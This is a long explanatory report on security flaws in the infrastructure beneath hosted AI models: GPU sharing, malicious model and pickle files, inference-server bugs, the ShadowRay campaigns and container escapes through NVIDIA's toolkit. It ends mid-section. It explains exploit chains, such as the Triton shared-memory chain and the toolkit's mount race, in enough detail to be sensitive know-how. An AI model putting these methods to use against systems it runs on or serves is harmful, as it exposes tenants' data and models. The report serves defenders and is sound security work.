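# Attacks on the Cloud Services and GPU Software Beneath AI Models

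## How AI models share machines in the cloud, and why that creates separate risks

An AI model is a large file of numbers that needs a computer to run it. The AI compute layer is everything beneath the model that lets it run: the program that accepts requests, the containers and drivers under that program, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and the networks and management systems that join many machines into one service. Much of this equipment is in data centres whose owners rent it out, and one machine often works for several customers at once. The provider has to keep the work of these customers, called tenants, separate. An attack on the compute layer uses a flaw in the equipment or an overly broad permission to get past that separation. The attacker may want to obtain the model file, read the prompts people send to it, or alter the answers on their way back.

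Attacks on the model itself work differently. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt to make the model do something its developers trained it to refuse. In data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored examples to the training set so that the model learns the wrong patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of such attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces them to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. In both attacks, the computer carries out its instructions correctly, and the weakness is in what the model learned.

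An attacker on the compute layer can bypass a model's refusals. Suppose a chatbot reliably refuses to reveal one patient's record to another. Someone with root access, which gives full control of a Linux system, can still copy the record from the memory of the machine running the chatbot. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, written by Huq, Lin and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, rates ten types of threat, including tampering with the model.

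### What a request passes through

Suppose a hospital clerk asks a hosted model to summarise a letter. The letter first reaches an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. Who controls that program depends on what the hospital bought. A managed AI platform is a cloud service that trains, stores or runs models for customers on machines the provider operates, and the provider often chooses the inference server. A GPU cloud, often called a "neocloud", is a provider whose main business is renting out GPUs, and customers usually install their own inference server. Either way, the server treats the model file it has loaded as safe, which is a risk because some model files contain program code as well as numbers.

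The server runs inside a container, a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares the host's kernel. The host is the physical or virtual machine whose operating system runs the containers, and the kernel is the core of that operating system, which allocates memory and devices. Customers commonly supply the container image, the files and settings from which a container starts, and the provider starts it. Once running, the container relies on the kernel to keep it isolated.

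An ordinary container cannot access a GPU. The GPU runtime provides access through a container toolkit on the host, libraries that the program loads, and a driver in the kernel. For NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA writes this software and the provider installs it. The toolkit runs with high privileges on the host, but some of the files and settings it handles come from the customer's image.

The next layer down is the kernel. The provider controls it unless the tenant has a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. In that case, the provider instead controls the hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machines that creates them and keeps them separate. A kernel trusts its drivers completely, so a mistake in the GPU driver is a mistake in the kernel. A hypervisor should treat everything it receives from a tenant's virtual machine as untrusted.

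The GPU holds both the model's numbers and the clerk's letter in its memory while it works. NVIDIA designs the chip, and the provider decides how to divide it. The chip relies on privileged software to set which memory each program may access.

Large models run across several networked machines, or nodes, which the provider usually manages with Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines. On some NVIDIA systems, a GPU can directly access the memory of a GPU in another node. According to Kubernetes' *DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs Overview*, the software sets up the links between these GPUs for one job and removes them when the job ends. For ordinary network traffic, Kubernetes by default lets every pod (a group of one or more containers that run together) communicate with every other pod in the cluster, without encryption, as Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*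 explains. Administrators can write rules to restrict this traffic, but the rules have no effect unless the cluster has a network plug-in that supports them.

The control plane, the management services that decide what runs where and who may do what in a cluster, did its part before the clerk typed anything. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation* sets out the order of events:

1. The customer asks for a pod and a GPU.
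2. A scheduler picks a node and a device.
3. The kubelet, an agent on that node, asks NVIDIA's plug-in to prepare the device.
4. The plug-in writes a description of the device files, settings and folders that the container needs.
5. The container runtime reads the description and starts the container.

The control plane accepts commands from anyone with a credential that has the right permissions. On a managed AI platform, such a credential can be very close to untrusted code. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of Attacking Cloud Service Providers, a course on testing cloud providers' defences, notes that a customer's training job often runs in the provider's account, under an identity that the provider assigned and the customer never sees.

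So every part of the system accepts something from its neighbours without checking it again. Attackers exploit this by following an attack path, a chain of steps that leads from their starting position to something of value. A flaw or a granted permission makes each step possible.

### Containers, virtual machines and tenants

How far an attacker can get from her first container depends heavily on whether she shares a kernel with anyone else. The Kubernetes project calls containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines because they share the host's kernel. A container is a process running on that kernel, and it mounts some of the host's system directories. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program beside it, can allow a container escape, in which an attacker inside a container gains control of the host. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only a simulated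 computer, and she needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or in something it exposes, to reach the host.

A user-space kernel is a middle option between a container alone and a virtual machine. It is an ordinary program that handles most of a container's requests itself, so few reach the real kernel. AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends either a user-space kernel or a very small virtual machine for tenants who can send commands directly to a shared cluster, on the assumption that they run untrusted code.

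This advice dates back to at least 2016, when Kubernetes' *Hypernetes* acknowledged that many users with several tenants needed more isolation than containers gave them. It also described the drawbacks of virtual machines, which started slowly and each took extra memory. Providers still weigh these drawbacks today, though lighter virtual machines have reduced them.

The word "tenant" also covers very different degrees of trust. A tenant may be a team inside one company, whose colleagues are unlikely to attack it, or a customer the provider knows little about beyond a card number. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant. It does offer namespaces, which are named compartments to which administrators can attach permissions. Namespaces control what a tenant may request from the control plane, but they don't isolate the kernel that two tenants' containers share on one node.

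A provider can give each tenant whole nodes, which limits what an escape exposes. But the Kubernetes project warns that these tenants still share the control plane, the cluster's central management service, and that a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions for lateral movement, the spread from one compromised machine or account to others. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security* even describes Kubernetes as a single-tenant system because everyone in the cluster shares one control plane.

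### Ways of sharing a GPU

GPUs are expensive, and many models leave most of a GPU idle. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes speech-recognition and text-to-speech models that each occupied an entire GPU while using a fraction of its memory. Providers therefore have good reason to run several programs on one GPU. The methods of sharing a GPU differ in how they separate the programs.

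| Arrangement | Who gets what | What keeps tenants apart |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU for a container | One container has the chip to itself | The host's kernel and GPU driver, which other containers on the host also use |
| Whole GPU for a virtual machine (passthrough) | The virtual machine loads its own driver and the host's driver stands aside | The hypervisor, and the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device may reach |
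| Time-slicing between containers | Programs take turns on the processors and draw on the same memory | The driver's switching between programs |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Up to seven partitions, each with its own processors and memory, run side by side | Circuits in the GPU |
| Virtual GPU | Each virtual machine sees a GPU of its own with a fixed share of memory | NVIDIA's manager on the hypervisor, together with the GPU's hardware |

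NVIDIA uses the term "time-slicing" for two products that differ in how well they isolate users from one another. For containers, NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that there is no memory or fault isolation between the sharers. Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* notes that a container which takes more memory than expected can disrupt the others. For virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPU software says the time-sliced mode provides strong memory and fault isolation in hardware. The two differ because a virtual GPU reserves a block of memory for one virtual machine until someone deletes that virtual GPU. A customer who sees "time-sliced GPU" in a provider's price list therefore cannot tell which of the two she would be renting.

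With virtual GPUs, the driver inside each virtual machine has direct access to the GPU for the operations where speed matters most, according to NVIDIA. Not every command therefore has to go through the manager on the hypervisor.

NVIDIA makes its strongest isolation claims for MIG. Its *Introduction* to MIG says each partition has its own path to memory, with separate ports on the chip's internal switch, banks of the level-2 cache, memory controllers and address lines. MIG can also be faster than time-slicing. In NVIDIA's test on a voice application, an A100 GPU handled about 1.00 requests per second with MIG and about 0.76 with time-slicing. However, time-slicing lets more workloads share a GPU and works on older chips.

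Kubernetes's claim that activity on one MIG partition cannot affect a container on another is too absolute. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on breaking GPU isolation, cites two earlier attacks that specifically targeted MIG. One, from 2023, concerns the GPU's store of recent address translations, which NVIDIA does not list among the parts MIG separates. The other, from 2026, concerns the partitioned cache itself.

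MIG is also limited because it divides only the GPU. Two containers on separate partitions still share one kernel, driver and toolkit, and an attacker who takes over the host controls every partition on it.

### The case for a separate attack path

In most accounts of computer break-ins, the intruder's first and hardest task is finding a way to run a program on somebody else's machine. Managed AI platforms sell that ability to their customers. Attacking Cloud Service Providers notes that on one large platform, anyone with permission to create a training job can run any program in the provider's own account. Doing so produces no suspicious event, because the log accurately records that a training job ran.

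GPU access also adds privileged software that an ordinary container doesn't need. A container cannot attach a device to itself, so software outside it with control over the host has to do it. *NVIDIAScape*, a disclosure by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how NVIDIA's toolkit registers hooks, small programs that run on the host with high privileges each time a GPU container starts. One hook inherited settings from the customer's image that it should have ignored, which allowed a hostile image to gain root on the host until NVIDIA fixed the toolkit in July 2025.

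That flaw is numbered CVE-2025-23266. A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. A second system, CVSS, scores severity from 0 to 10 using fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account first and how much they could read, change or shut down. Scores of 9.0 or higher are rated critical. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this flaw at 9.0 in its entry *CVE-2025-23266*, and The Hacker News (2025) lists two related flaws at 9.0 and 8.3.

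A base score measures how severe a flaw could be, not how often attackers exploit it or how exposed a given company is. Wiz advises that the risk from this flaw depends on whether a machine runs images from untrusted sources, regardless of whether it faces the internet. A firm that runs only its own images is therefore at much less risk than a platform that runs anyone's, though the score is 9.0 for both. Some weaknesses never receive a score. Wiz researchers uploaded a model with a program hidden in it to the hosting service Hugging Face, which ran the program. Running customers' models was the service's job, so there was no bug to catalogue.

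Sharing a machine increases the damage an attack can do. According to Alibaba Cloud, an attacker who controls one host in a cluster can collect all the passwords, configuration and storage attached to that host, and try to spread from there. If five tenants have containers on the host, one container escape exposes all five, including any who made no mistake. Some customers may not know whose machines they depend on. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention a breach at the model-hosting company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

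And no training of the model repairs any of this. A developer can spend months teaching a model to keep secrets, and a faulty driver will still hand over its memory. The repair has to come from NVIDIA, or from whoever runs the hosts, and the developer may have no way to check that it has happened. (The reverse holds as well. A perfect driver does not stop a jailbreak.)

### The objection that these are ordinary cloud flaws

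Some researchers who find these flaws think the "AI" label does more harm than good. Wiz calls them "old-school" infrastructure vulnerabilities and contrasts them with the futuristic AI attacks that get the attention. Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho told a security conference that "AI security is infrastructure security". *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes a managed AI platform as shared computing under "a thin AI veneer", and traces each of its five attack techniques to an earlier chapter about ordinary cloud services.

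They are right about the mechanics. Privileged programs that trust the wrong input and accounts with too many permissions are among the oldest mistakes in computing. The standard remedies are old too: installing updates, granting fewer permissions, and separating customers with virtual machines. The objection also weakens one part of the case above. Any cloud that rents out virtual machines runs its customers' programs on purpose, so the course goes too far when it presents this as the one decisive novelty of AI platforms. People's expectations may differ, though, since they are used to thinking of an uploaded model as data.

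But "separate" here means separate from attacks on the model. If anything, the objection strengthens that argument, because training the model better could not fix an ordinary driver flaw.

GPUs also make the usual remedies harder to apply. A provider that moves a tenant from a container into a virtual machine has to give that virtual machine access to a GPU. The provider can either dedicate a whole chip to it or add virtual GPU software, which is more privileged code that may have flaws of its own. Outsiders have trouble checking such systems. Even NVIDIA's confidential computing, a hardware protection that is meant to keep data secret from the machine's operator, has a proprietary design that Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found complex and difficult to inspect in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

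Another risk is that many AI providers depend on the same GPU software. Ben-Sasson and Riancho targeted NVIDIA's toolkit because GPUs were the one thing all AI providers had in common, and a single flaw in it got them into two competing companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Ordinary cloud software also has shared components, but a provider can replace a web server it distrusts, whereas it has far less choice about the software that drives a data centre full of NVIDIA GPUs.

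## How outsiders get code running: uploaded models, datasets and inference servers

A customer who rents a GPU can run programs on the provider's machine. An attacker without that access, including a customer whose platform accepts only models or prompts, has to find another way to run code. She can hide it in a file that somebody else will load, or send an inference server a request that it mishandles. The code runs with the permissions of the software that executes it. In an inference server's container, that usually means access to the model, the prompts passing through and any passwords the server uses.

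### Files that run code when someone loads them

Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk, whether a list of numbers or a whole model with its settings. Rebuilding an object from the file is called deserialization. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the object along with the data. Python executes those instructions as it reads the file, which makes deserialization dangerous. The instructions can call functions, and the format itself doesn't limit which ones, so whoever made the file can use it to start a program of their own. That program runs during loading, before the victim has sent the model a prompt.

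No Python update can stop pickle files from running code, because pickle is designed to reconstruct arbitrary objects. CERT/CC advises projects to use a format such as JSON or msgpack instead, which can represent numbers, text and lists but can't call functions. PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most models, had already used pickle for its model files for years when CERT/CC gave this advice, and many people still share models that way.

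Datasets carry the same risk if they come as pickle files or with a Python script that fetches and arranges the records. Debugging files can carry it too. SGLang, a popular open-source inference server, included a script that replayed the requests leading up to a crash, and it used pickle to read the saved records. Anyone who could write to the folder of crash records could run code on the machine of an engineer who used the script to investigate. CERT/CC judged that few installations would meet the conditions for this attack, but that its impact would be high.

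Some models come with code openly. Their designers invented a component that the standard libraries lack, so the model's folder on Hugging Face includes Python files, and an entry called `auto_map` in its configuration tells the loading program which ones to use. The user decides whether to allow this through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The inference server vLLM has failed to enforce that decision in several ways:

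- In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, the fault is a single fixed value. vLLM's code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, set the option to "true" whatever the user had chosen.
- Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026012220* (2026) describes a flaw in how vLLM handled `auto_map` during start-up. The server didn't properly check the entry before loading the code it pointed to.
- vLLM did check the activation function that a model asked for (a small formula applied inside each layer), but its developers wrote the check as an `assert`. Python programmers use that statement for debugging, and Python skips it in "optimized" mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a malicious model could then run any code on the server.

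Reviewers can easily miss the last mistake because the check is in the source code and works in testing. The check disappears when an operator turns on a setting that sounds like a harmless speedup.

Attackers can also hide code in a less obvious place, the chat template. This template, usually included in the model file, puts a conversation into the layout the model expects, with markers that show who is speaking. Many templates use Jinja, a language from web development that can evaluate expressions as well as fill in text. CERT/CC reported in April 2026 that SGLang processed these templates without a sandbox, a restricted mode that blocks dangerous operations. An attacker could publish a model with code in its template, and the code would run once someone used the server's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance. CERT/CC recommended using Jinja's sandboxed mode to fix this.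 The SGLang maintainers did not respond.

### Safer formats and file scanners

The model in that attack was a GGUF file. GGUF stores a model's numbers and some descriptive fields, and it contains no pickle, so a cautious user might well have preferred it. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, is simpler still. A safetensors file has a short header with names and sizes, followed by the numbers. Loading it means copying the numbers into memory, and it contains no instructions to execute. PyTorch's "weights only" mode for its older files rejects everything except a short list of harmless types.

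These measures work well against pickle attacks, but only if the loading program enforces them. According to CERT/CC, SGLang could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted mode for `.bin` files when it updated a model's weights from disk. An attacker who publishes a model chooses its file format, so a server that accepts both safe and unsafe formats is about as exposed as one that accepts only unsafe ones. A safe format for the weights also doesn't protect against malicious code in a template or Python files that come with them.

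Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them and compare the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. This catches careless attackers, but nobody has a complete list, because a great many functions in Python and its add-on libraries can start a program indirectly. SGLang's loader had a filter of this kind, called SafeUnpickler, and CERT/CC reported that an attacker could bypass it because its list was incomplete. A list of permitted functions is safer, because a missing entry stops a legitimate model from loading and somebody complains, whereas a missing entry on a forbidden list lets an attack succeed unnoticed.

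### Inside an inference server

An inference server looks like one program to its users, with one address, but it normally consists of several. A front end receives the request, checks the user's key and turns the text into numbers. A scheduler groups requests so that the GPU can work on many at once. Worker processes, often one for each GPU, hold the model and do the arithmetic. These programs exchange messages constantly. To make this traffic fast, many developers use shared memory, which several programs on a machine can read and write, or ZeroMQ, a messaging library that also works between machines. Developers tend to assume that messages on these internal channels came from another part of the same server.

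The security firm X41 audited vLLM's source code and found a way past the key check in its front end, which CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass* rates at 9.1 out of 10. vLLM required a key only for certain addresses on the server. It determined which address a request was for partly from the Host header, which the sender writes, so an attacker could alter the header to make a protected address look unprotected. The request data also contained the correct address in a form the sender couldn't distort this way.

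Two flaws in SGLang let outsiders obtain API keys or model weights without running any code. In one configuration, a status page returned the server's API keys to anyone who asked. The other flaw affected servers whose operators had set no keys. A stranger could connect over the network, call the functions SGLang uses to copy a model's weights between sets of GPUs, and receive the entire model, which is some companies' main asset.

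### The Triton chain

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider could take it over by combining three flaws, each unremarkable on its own.

Triton supports models from many frameworks by handing each request to a suitable "backend". Wiz studied the Python backend because it is popular and several other backends depend on it. This backend has two parts, one that handles requests and another that runs the model's code. They exchange data through a region of shared memory with a long random name, and the design relied on outsiders not knowing that name.

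Wiz found that an oversized request to Triton could cause an error, and that the error message sent back to the user included the full name of Triton's private shared memory region. Triton also lets customers avoid sending large inputs over the network by placing the data in a shared memory region of their own and giving Triton its name. Triton didn't check whether the named region belonged to the customer, so an attacker could supply the name from the error message and then use ordinary requests to make Triton read from and write to its own private memory.

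That memory also held the data structures that the two parts of the backend used to control each other. An attacker could alter them to make the server misbehave and eventually run her code. Wiz outlined two ways to do this but withheld the details.

Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on August 4. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* counted more than a dozen Triton flaws in the same announcement. One of the three flaws in the chain had a severity score of only 5.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*. Severity scores rate each flaw on its own, so they are a poor guide when attackers combine flaws. A security team that fixes only flaws scored above 7 and postpones the rest would have left this one unpatched.

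vLLM had a similar problem with a different kind of secret. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses in memory, so that an attacker who manages to corrupt the memory doesn't know where to aim. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library produced an error containing one of these addresses, and vLLM passed it on to the sender. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* puts the effect at a drop from 4 billion possible guesses to about 8. The attacker could then exploit a separate memory error in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images. The combination scores 9.8, though GitLab's advisory database notes that servers without a video model were not affected.

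Developers write detailed error messages to help honest users, and the details are usually harmless. The simple precaution is to keep the details in the server's log and send the user a general message.

### One mistake copied between servers

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, received messages through ZeroMQ and deserialized them with pickle without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could connect to that channel could therefore run code on the server. ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenience function that receives and deserializes a message in one call.

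Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in several inference servers. Its paper *ShadowMQ* attributes the similarity to developers copying whole files from other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Software | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
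| vLLM | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on the sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete repairs |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (a research project) | No repair |

Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by removing its cause. NVIDIA kept pickle but added an HMAC, a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute, so the server can reject messages from senders without the key. An attacker who steals the key, or takes over a worker that holds it, can still send a malicious pickle to the other workers. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* describes vLLM's flaw as not completely fixed, because switching the default engine leaves the old code in place.

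It is unclear how many servers were open to this attack. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ channels on the public internet and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ, so the total mostly measures how often people carelessly leave it exposed.

SGLang shows how hard the pattern is to remove once a large program depends on it. In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more flaws of this type, in the parts that generate images and that split work between machines. A third appeared in the scheduler. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a fourth, from July, in a backup mechanism for models that spread their work over many specialised parts. By then the maintainers had begun moving their internal messages to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

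Operators can expose these internal channels to the internet just by following official instructions, as the scheduler flaw shows. By default, only programs on the same machine could reach SGLang's scheduler. But Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* found that every serving example in the official installation guide changed this setting to accept connections from any network. Operators wanted the front end to be reachable, and the same setting also opened the scheduler's channel.

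Other projects made similar mistakes in the second half of 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records unsafe deserialization in the server LightLLM. LMCache, an add-on that lets vLLM reuse earlier calculations, let strangers run code if its server listened on an address other machines could reach. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that no patch existed. vLLM itself needed another fix, released in version 0.32.0, for a deserialization flaw that vuln.today says affected only servers that ran across several machines and used an unusual cache setting.

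Some of these flaws did not depend on pickle. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, is written in C and C++. Its optional server for spreading a model over several machines skipped a size check when a copy operation involved an empty array. The copy could then overwrite memory it should not have touched, according to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026). SGLang also had a flaw in October, which OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) traces to a function that evaluated text from a remote sender as Python code. The first affected version was 0.5.10, the release that fixed the March flaws.

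| Flaw made public in 2026 | Cause | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | Loaded a model's own code without a proper check | 0.10.1 to 0.14.0 | Patch available |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Error message revealed a memory address | 0.8.3 up to 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | Safety check vanished in optimized mode | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-48746 | Key check relied on text from the sender | 0.3.0 to 0.21.x | 0.22.0 |
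| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and 3060 | Pickle messages from unchecked senders | Before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, six flaws of July 30 | Incomplete pickle filter, exposed keys and weights, among others | Not specified | None at publication |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Skipped size check | Builds b11450 to b12657 | Build b12658 |

The affected range for the `auto_map` flaw comes from Vulners' *vLLM code injection vulnerability*.

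A version number in the last column doesn't always mean that the developers removed the cause. vLLM can accept embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for text, directly from users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes how anyone with access to this feature could crash the server with malformed data, and possibly run code on it. Version 0.11.1 switched the feature off by default, but operators who needed it switched it back on, and the flaw reappeared under a new vulnerability number. According to NixOS's security tracker, the first fix did not address the root cause.

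Inference servers also process many users' requests in one program, so a flaw can harm those users even if nobody breaks in. In vLLM versions 0.20.1 to 0.28.x, a client could crash the engine for everyone on the server by asking the model to stop at a word that wasn't in its vocabulary. In a newer part of vLLM, the same flaw could overwrite other data on the GPU.

### Ray and the open door

Most of these flaws were plainly accidents, and the developers said so, but Ray's developers said its lack of a login was deliberate. Ray is an open-source framework for distributing Python work over a cluster of machines, and many companies use it to train and serve models. It runs jobs that users send through a web interface, and for years this interface had no login of any kind.

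Security researchers reported five flaws in Ray in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four and declined to treat the fifth, the missing login, as a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach its interface is someone the operator has already decided to trust. In its view, operators should keep strangers out by securing the network around the cluster. Anyscale also worried that a login would give operators false confidence and lead them to stop protecting the network. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

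This position is reasonable, because many tools are safe on a closed network but dangerous on an open one, and Ray's documentation warned against exposing it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still carries the label "Disputed". In practice, the label meant that ordinary update processes had no repaired version to install.

Attackers had begun using the open interface by late 2023. In March 2024 Oligo made the campaign public under the name ShadowRay and called it the first known attack on AI workloads in the wild. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines and stole passwords and data. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 315 affected hosts that same month (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). Censys counted machines visible at the time, and Oligo may have included machines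 inside each cluster or earlier victims, but the gap is large enough that neither figure should be taken as settled. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside (summarised in Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*).

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. Oligo discovered it in November 2025, but it may have started in September 2024. The group submitted jobs through the open interface, as a customer would, then used Ray's scheduler to place a job on every machine in the cluster. This let it spread without exploiting another flaw. It looked for clusters with expensive NVIDIA GPUs, limited itself to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard. The group distributed its software through the code-hosting site GitLab until GitLab removed the account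 on November 5. By November 10 it was working from GitHub.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also found more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The increase still weakens Anyscale's argument, which depended on operators reading the warning and acting on it, because a great many evidently hadn't.

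Three days after Oligo's report, Anyscale announced Ray's first built-in login. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that every machine and user of a cluster must present the same secret token. The login was off by default in 2.52.0, the first version to include it, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated that default 9.3 for severity. Version 2.59 turned the login on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine, but a cluster started by hand without a token still ran unprotected, with a warning. Version 2.61 extends the login to every cluster, although in November 2026 Ray's documentation for its released version still described this as a future change.

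Everyone on a Ray cluster shares one token, so it blocks outsiders but doesn't isolate users from one another. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Ray's documentation warns against exposing a cluster to the internet with only a token to protect it. Tenants who don't trust one another still need separate clusters, as Anyscale originally advised.

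Another flaw, in Ray, showed more clearly that a closed network is not sufficient. Ray was designed to block requests from web browsers by checking the line of text in which a browser identifies itself, but some browsers let a web page change that line. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, a trick that makes a browser treat a private address as part of the attacker's website. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that just visiting a malicious page could run the attacker's code on a developer's machine. A firewall around the network wouldn't have helped, because the request came from the developer's own browser, which was already inside. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using it against older versions and gave federal agencies three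 days to update, as The Next Web reported in *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

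## The NVIDIA Container Toolkit and escapes to the host

Most of the attacks in the previous section leave the attacker inside a container, which she has to escape to reach other tenants on the same machine. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found ways to do this through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. The toolkit runs while a container is starting, and the flaws come from how it handles the container's image, so an attacker needs to control an image. A customer of a GPU cloud often controls one because she supplies her own. Someone who has broken into a running inference server first has to find a way to start another container from an image she controls. An outsider can also publish a malicious image and wait for an engineer to run it.

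### What the toolkit does when a container starts

Docker, a popular program for running containers, uses a smaller program called runc to create them. Wiz explains that the toolkit, once installed, makes itself Docker's default runtime, so it receives each container's configuration first. It adds a hook to the configuration and passes it to runc, which sets up the container's isolated view of the system and then runs the hook. The hook mounts the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's driver libraries and tools into the container. Mounting makes a file or folder appear at a second place in the file system without copying it. Then runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

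The hook has control over the host's files, and it runs after the customer's files are in place but before some of the container's restrictions are. If it mishandles one of the customer's files, nothing inside the container limits the damage.

The hook depends on the customer's files because it has to put the libraries where programs in the image will look for them, and that location varies between images. Another hook updates the container's index of libraries so that programs can find the new ones.

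In Kubernetes clusters, a program called the GPU Operator installs and manages the toolkit on the nodes. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, some of the operator's components must access the host's files and devices, restart system services, and load kernel modules. NVIDIA advises giving only administrators access to the operator's namespace. This protects the operator's settings, but a tenant can attack with a malicious image without access to them.

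NVIDIA also supports a newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI). The toolkit writes a list of the devices, mounts and hooks that a container needs, and the container software applies the list. CDI avoids some of the older code, which mattered for the first of the major flaws.

### CVE-2024-0132: a check that went out of date

The Wiz researchers who found this flaw had first set out to learn whether a shared GPU could expose one customer's models or prompts to another, because they had noticed that AI providers often ran several customers' containers on one GPU. They started with NVIDIA's kernel modules, but put the GPU research aside when they saw how much the toolkit did with customers' files.

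The flaw involved compatibility libraries, which are copies of certain NVIDIA libraries that some images include. They let a program built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, run on an older driver. The toolkit looked for them in one folder of the image and mounted them in the container's main library folder. Both folders are inside the container, but the toolkit did the mounting from the host, where the container's file system is just a folder. A path that led up and out of that folder would reach the host's own files.

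To guard against this, the toolkit worked out where every path led before it mounted anything, following any symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another location. It then mounted the libraries one after another without checking the paths again.

But each mount changes the file system. An attacker could arrange her image so that the first mount covered the folder containing the next library. That library's path was the same as during the check, but it now led to a link pointing outside the container. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the host's entire file system inside the attacker's container.

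Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Exploiting one usually takes luck or repeated attempts, because the attacker has to change a file in the brief gap between the check and the use. Here the toolkit's own mounts made the change, in a predictable order, so the attacker didn't have to get the timing right.

The host's files appeared in the container as read-only. An attacker could still read other customers' data and send commands to programs on the host. Programs on a Linux machine often communicate through sockets, which appear in the file system like files, and a program can send messages through a socket even when the folder around it is read-only. Docker accepts commands through one of these sockets. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that, according to Docker's security team, anyone with access to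 this interface effectively has root on the host. An attacker could therefore tell Docker to start a second container with full control of the machine.

Wiz confirmed that the flaw could also mount host folders inside a sandbox run by gVisor, Google's user-space kernel. This makes sense because gVisor handles requests from programs inside the container, and here the toolkit did the mounting from outside. The last step of the attack, through Docker's socket, needed changes to work with gVisor on some Linux systems. Ben-Sasson and Riancho still recommend gVisor in their conference talk, alongside virtual machines.

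### An incomplete repair

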